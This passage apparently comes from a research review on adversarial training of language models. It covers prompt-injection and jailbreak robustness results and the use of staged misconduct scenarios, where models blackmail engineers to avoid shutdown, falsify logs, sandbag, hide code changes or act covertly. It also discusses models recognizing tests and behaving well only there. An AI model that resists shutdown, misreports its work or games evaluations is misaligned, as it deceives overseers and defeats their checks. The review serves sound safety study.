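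OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The gains against injection did not obviously carry over to these jailbreaks or to ordinary conversations. In OpenAI's tests, Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. From a replay of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI also predicted that Sol would produce disallowed content at about the same overall rate as GPT-5.5.

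### Does it help to train the attacker too?

In smaller experiments on direct injections, OpenAI compared a fixed attacker model, a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the attacker trained alongside it improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust. But training the attacker takes extra computation, so the comparison doesn't show which method gives the most protection for the same amount of computation.

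An academic study, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), had found a similar advantage for jailbreaks. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request from WildJailbreak to make it harder to judge, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

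The paper justifies the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. The defender tries to maximize a score and the attacker tries to minimize it. A refusal always scores 0, and an unsafe answer scores below 0. Suppose the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender must score at least 0 on average, since it could otherwise switch to refusing everything. If any prompt gave it a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the average below 0. So at equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

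The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and a model that refuses everything satisfies it too. It also requires a true equilibrium, where no better attack exists, and KataGo's weaknesses show that self-play can fall far short of one.

The experiments started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The comparison model trained on a fixed collection of attacks, and two of the runs below added ordinary chat examples.

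| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes answered | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 93.7% | 99.2% | 82.3% |
| Fixed attacks | 69.5% | 54.2% | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| Co-training | 53.6% | 53.7% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Fixed attacks and chat examples | 43.2% | 45.2% | 89.4% | 68.2% |
| Co-training and chat examples | 24.0% | 39.6% | 80.6% | 69.3% |

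Co-training clearly helped against WildJailbreak attacks, which came from the same source as the training requests. The benefit was much smaller against "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of jailbreaks that users wrote and shared. Without chat examples, there was almost no benefit.

After co-training with chat examples, the model also refused 19.4% of harmless look-alikes, compared with 10.6% after training on fixed attacks. It still answered four out of five, which supports Liu and colleagues' claim that their safety gains don't come from trivial refusals, but part of its advantage over the fixed-attack version may come from greater caution. A co-trained version that didn't reason before replying resisted almost every attack but answered only 47% of the look-alikes. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed, but every version became worse at following instructions.

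Co-training also produced attacks 21.8% more varied, by one measure, than those of an attacker facing a fixed defender. The attacker with the fixed defender kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it had to rewrite. It also stopped preserving the intent of about half the requests, although Liu and colleagues rewarded it for preserving intent.

OpenAI found that co-training with a single defender often narrowed the attacks. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, because they compared co-training to training the attacker against a fixed defender, not against many defenders. They also gave the attacker a different request to rewrite each time, which would have encouraged variety.

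### Other laboratories and later models

OpenAI's paper lists Anthropic among the developers that use reinforcement learning to train models against attacks. In the 2025 competition, outside attackers had low success rates against Anthropic's models, at 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. The highest rate was 8.5%, against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed on 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

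Meta's SecAlign 70B was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but it was still among the open models that were generally less robust than Claude and GPT. General ability doesn't explain the differences well. Across the models, attack success correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more, but the competition can't isolate the effect of adversarial training because the companies' models differ in many other ways.

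For OpenAI, the best outside evidence comes from Gray Swan, the company that ran the 2025 competition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's arenas in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker's estimated chance of succeeding at least once was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training. Sol had resisted every replayed attack from 2025, so newer attacks and repeated attempts revealed weaknesses that did not show up in the older test.

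Astra's improvement also looks much larger when the attacks come from GPT-Red. On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell only about threefold. That chance can remain high even when each attempt rarely works, which could explain part of the gap. But a gap would also be expected if Astra had partly specialized in resisting GPT-Red.

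OpenAI separated training from testing more clearly for jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed tests of Astra came from an attacker that supplied none of the training data. Its multi-turn tests also used new attackers, quite different from those in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. However, OpenAI chose those attackers itself, and Gray Swan's attacks predate Astra, so neither test involved outsiders adapting their attacks to the finished model.

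## Models trained on staged tests of misconduct

A prompt injection comes from an outside attacker, but an agent could also misbehave when nobody asks it to. It might falsify a log to meet a target, or blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Developers rarely see such serious misconduct in ordinary use, so they write fictional situations in which misconduct would help the model reach a goal, and record what it does. If the model deceives someone, sabotages something or breaks a rule, the scenario is a failure witness, and developers can train on it by supplying a well-behaved response.

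Training a model on staged tests of misconduct could lower its failure rate in two ways. The model might become less willing to misbehave, or it might get better at recognizing staged tests and behave well only in those.

### Writing the scenarios

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes scenarios that experts wrote by hand. In one, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it can blackmail the chief technology officer to avoid being shut down. Others give it a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. The scenarios have limited variety because writers produce many versions of a few stories.

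An auditing model produces scenarios much faster. With Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing the behaviour to look for. The auditing model then invents a system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A separate model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results on 181 seed instructions.

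Invented details can reveal that a scenario is a test. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the environment, such as tool results that contradict each other, from clues in the task itself, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals. Developers can fix the environment, but the task clues are often what makes misconduct tempting. Anthropic rewrote its seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible moves back to the auditor. Together these changes reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. They also hid some opportunities for misconduct so well that models missed them, so a low failure rate on a realistic test doesn't always mean that the model noticed an opportunity and chose not to take it.

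### Measuring realism

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. To avoid relying on what the tested model writes, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model sees a staged transcript beside a real one and has to pick out the test. The win rate is

$$W=\frac{\text{pairs in which the judge takes the staged transcript for the real one}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

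A rate of 50% would mean the judge was doing no better than guessing. The rate for Petri's coding scenarios rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

Those scenarios tested for cheating on impossible programming tasks. A scenario that let the model prevent its own shutdown was much harder to disguise. Its win rate was close to zero even with the borrowed material, and reached only 19.3% after the researchers also rewrote the seed instruction. The judge also treated real conversations as suspect when they contained harmful requests. Models can therefore misclassify unusual real situations as tests, so it is hard to predict how they would treat a real emergency.

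The win rate also has weaknesses. *Measuring eval awareness* found that the same transcript can win or lose depending on whether the judge reads it first or second. Models also identified tests more confidently when they saw one transcript alone.

OpenAI's older tests are even easier to spot. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. In each group of traditional tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to base most of these judgements on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in 26.8% of scenarios designed to tempt it into scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations.

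### Training against covert actions

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly. Covert actions include secretly breaking rules and deliberately underperforming on tests. In the method, deliberative alignment, researchers give a model written principles and collect examples of it reasoning about them before acting. They then train the model on the reasoning and actions, without the principles in its prompt, followed by reinforcement learning.

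The researchers tested the models on 26 kinds of scenario that differed from the training data. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some failures remained, and further red-teaming found additional ones. The improvement therefore carried over to new scenarios, though these were also staged.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's work, Hobbhahn describes how the researchers checked whether test recognition affected the results. They took transcripts in which the model had reasoned that it might be in a test, removed that reasoning and let the model continue. Covert actions became more common, and they became less common when the researchers inserted such reasoning into other transcripts. Both effects were partial, possibly because deleting the visible reasoning doesn't delete everything the model has inferred.

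Some of the alignment training also at least doubled how often the model mentioned being tested, even though the researchers had removed transcripts with such remarks from the early training data.

A rough calculation suggests that this could explain only part of the drop. Suppose o3 mentioned a test in 20% of runs before training and 40% afterwards, and never acted covertly in the runs where it did. Its overall rate of covert actions before training was 13%, so the rate in the other 80% of runs would have been 16.25%. If training had only doubled how often o3 mentioned a test, the overall rate would have fallen only to 9.75%.

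For test recognition to explain the whole drop to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognize about 97.5% of the tests, mostly without mentioning it. That is possible, since GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every scheming test when asked. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Some real change in conduct seems likely, though the experiment can't show how much.

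### Awareness without staged training

A model can also come to recognize tests more often without ever training on a staged one. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests during a part of its training that aimed only at capabilities. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers increased this awareness in an open model.

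OpenAI also measured "metagaming", a broader category that includes any reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight outside the scenario's story. The table compares a version of o3 from late in capabilities training with the one OpenAI released. Between the two, o3 went through its regular alignment training, not the covert-action training.

| Staged test | Metagaming, before and after | Misconduct, before and after |
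|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to act honestly for good reasons on the log test or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. On the underperformance test, metagaming and misconduct rose together. Thinking about a test doesn't always make a model behave better, partly because the model can guess wrong about what the test rewards.

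### Correct actions or good reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 out of misconduct. They first trained it on transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, drawn from thousands of staged scenarios much like the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. They then produced better responses to the same kind of scenario by adding an instruction to the system prompt, for example to value openness and respect for rules. They removed the instruction before training on these responses, which now usually explained why the misconduct would be wrong.

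Their last dataset consisted of "difficult advice" conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. None of these conversations involved staged misconduct by the model.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the three staged tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
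| Similar scenarios, ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is the most informative result, because both sets used the same kind of situation and showed the model behaving well. The failures were useful training data only when the responses gave good reasons. The model in the covert-action study was also trained on reasoning about principles, not just on correct actions.

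In the advice data, the quality of the answers mattered more than how much the situations differed from the test. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct after training on the advice data was 19%, barely below where it started.

Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios close to the three tests did not reduce misconduct on this assessment, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score. This is evidence that the effects of training on advice carried over more widely, although this assessment is also staged, by auditing models.

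Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, and it took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 test prompts. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on scenarios like the blackmail tests. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 was also significantly more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict.

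Anthropic declined to publish full results from the suite for Claude Haiku 4.5, the only other released model that trained on such scenarios. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the system card's explanation that the model had often said it was in a test, and that Anthropic suspected it usually knew even when it didn't say so.

More varied training data also helped, though less. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system prompts to ordinary training conversations about harmful requests, along with descriptions of tools the model never needed. Misconduct on the staged tests then fell somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, which may be why it hadn't prepared Claude for work as an agent.

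### Teaching the principles first

Demonstrations can be ambiguous even when they are all correct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one set the reason was affordability, and in the other it was a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

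A model trained on disguised harmful requests could fit its data by refusing anything with the disguise, and training on staged misconduct could have the same problem. A model trained on 10,000 stories in which it declines to blackmail an engineer could learn that blackmail is wrong, or that stories with a convenient secret in the email are traps. The demonstrations may fit both lessons equally well.

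Li and colleagues tried to settle the ambiguity beforehand by training models first on documents that discuss a set of principles and the reasons for them, then on simple conversations that followed those principles. In the test, the models again played a company email agent that might be replaced.

| Model | Before this training | Conversations with written reasoning only | Documents, then conversations |
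|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage didn't hold at every scale. With up to 80,000 conversations, written reasoning alone brought Qwen3's misconduct close to zero, about as low as with the documents.

Li and colleagues also compared explaining the values behind five rules with splitting the rules into detailed subrules, keeping the two texts equally long. Both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

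OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found much less benefit from a related method. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Both copies then went through reasoning training without safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour did better. On more realistic chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that had led to deception, the two copies usually scored about the same. In agent tests, neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents.

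These results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing good or bad actions in fictional scenarios, whereas Li and colleagues' documents explained principles and were followed by training on conversations that applied them. But on several of OpenAI's chat tests, training on documents about misbehaving AIs improved conduct as much as training on documents about well-behaved ones. Perhaps any discussion of alignment made the tests easier to recognize, a possibility OpenAI says future work should check. The same effect could equally explain why some methods appear to succeed.

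### Taking the staged scenarios out

Anthropic removed scenarios resembling its misconduct tests from the training of Claude Opus 4.5, partly to make the model less likely to recognize tests. An early version of the model mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training the rate had risen to about Sonnet 4.5's level.

Anthropic suspects that it taught the model to think carefully about why a user might be asking something, and that "this is a test" is often a sensible answer. The difficult-advice data is part of the same approach, so its good results on staged tests could also be partly due to the model recognizing the tests. Training on reasons may improve behavior more generally than training on actions, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring behavior with tests the model may recognize.

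Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in ordinary use. In one audit, an early version of Opus 4.5 searched the web and found invented reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. It answered the user from what it already knew and did not mention the reports. Internal signals associated with prompt injections were active, and so was one associated with the model holding back its true thoughts. Anthropic traces the behaviour to training against prompt injection, which had taught the model not to mention inputs it distrusted. If the reports had been true, the user would have received an outdated answer without knowing that the search had contradicted it.

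Recognition of tests has continued to grow in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal signals largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks underestimates its awareness.

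In 2024, researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model and found that adversarial training could leave the behaviour in place while making it harder to detect.

### Telling changed conduct from test recognition

The most direct experiment would suppress test recognition in a model both before and after the training. Suppose the training cut misconduct on staged tests from 20% to 1%, and the original model misbehaves 25% of the time with recognition suppressed. If the trained model stays near 1% under the same suppression, its conduct has changed. If it also rises to 25%, the training taught it only to recognize tests. A result of 10% would mean both had happened. Researchers need the original model's rate to judge whether 10% is a good result.

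Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic researchers weakened the internal signals that Sonnet 4.5 used to represent a situation as fake or suspicious. The model then misbehaved more in some cases, so recognizing tests had been improving its scores. But it still behaved at least as well as previous Claude models, which suggests that its conduct had improved too.

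Changing a model's internal signals is a crude method, though. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that raising or lowering test awareness in open models changed how they handled harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. The intervention might also increase misconduct by disrupting something other than test awareness.

Better evidence would come from situations that the model can't distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues came close with coding agents by replaying about 120,000 real sessions by OpenAI employees, with another model simulating the tools. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and similar aids, a judge mistook the replay for the real session 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Comparing models with and without a given kind of alignment training on such replays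 would be a much stricter test of that training than using more invented blackmail scenarios.

Replays, like any sample of ordinary use, would still miss the rarest misconduct. Staged scenarios remain necessary to test for it, though their results are harder to interpret.

Developers can also build tests from misconduct that has already happened. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks inside the company, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. Most studies of staged misconduct don't show that connection, but OpenAI changed other safeguards at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic reports that agents still alter records and hide code changes in broader simulated deployments, even after developers had largely eliminated blackmail in the original tests.

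### Searching for ordinary questions

Another approach looks for failures in response to everyday questions instead of dramatic scenarios. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of questions instead of single prompts. One model proposes a category, such as requests for a numbered list of prison survival items. A second writes varied questions that fit it, the tested model answers them, and a third scores how badly each answer breaks a chosen principle. In one version, reinforcement learning improves only the model that proposes categories. The question-writing model stays fixed so that it can't drift towards strange wording that happens to cause failures.

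In the prison category, GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks. Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist jokes when asked for funny names for women's courses. Many differently worded questions in a category cause the same failure, so it is more likely to occur in real use than a failure that depends on a single carefully tuned prompt. The questions also look less like a test than a story about blackmail does.

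The search ranks categories by their scores alone, so it still favours severe failures over frequent ones, as in the example of the invented chatbot with two unrelated failures. Weighting each category by how often users ask questions in it would correct this. Rahn and colleagues used their categories to audit models, so it is still unknown whether training on those categories would work better than training on staged misconduct.
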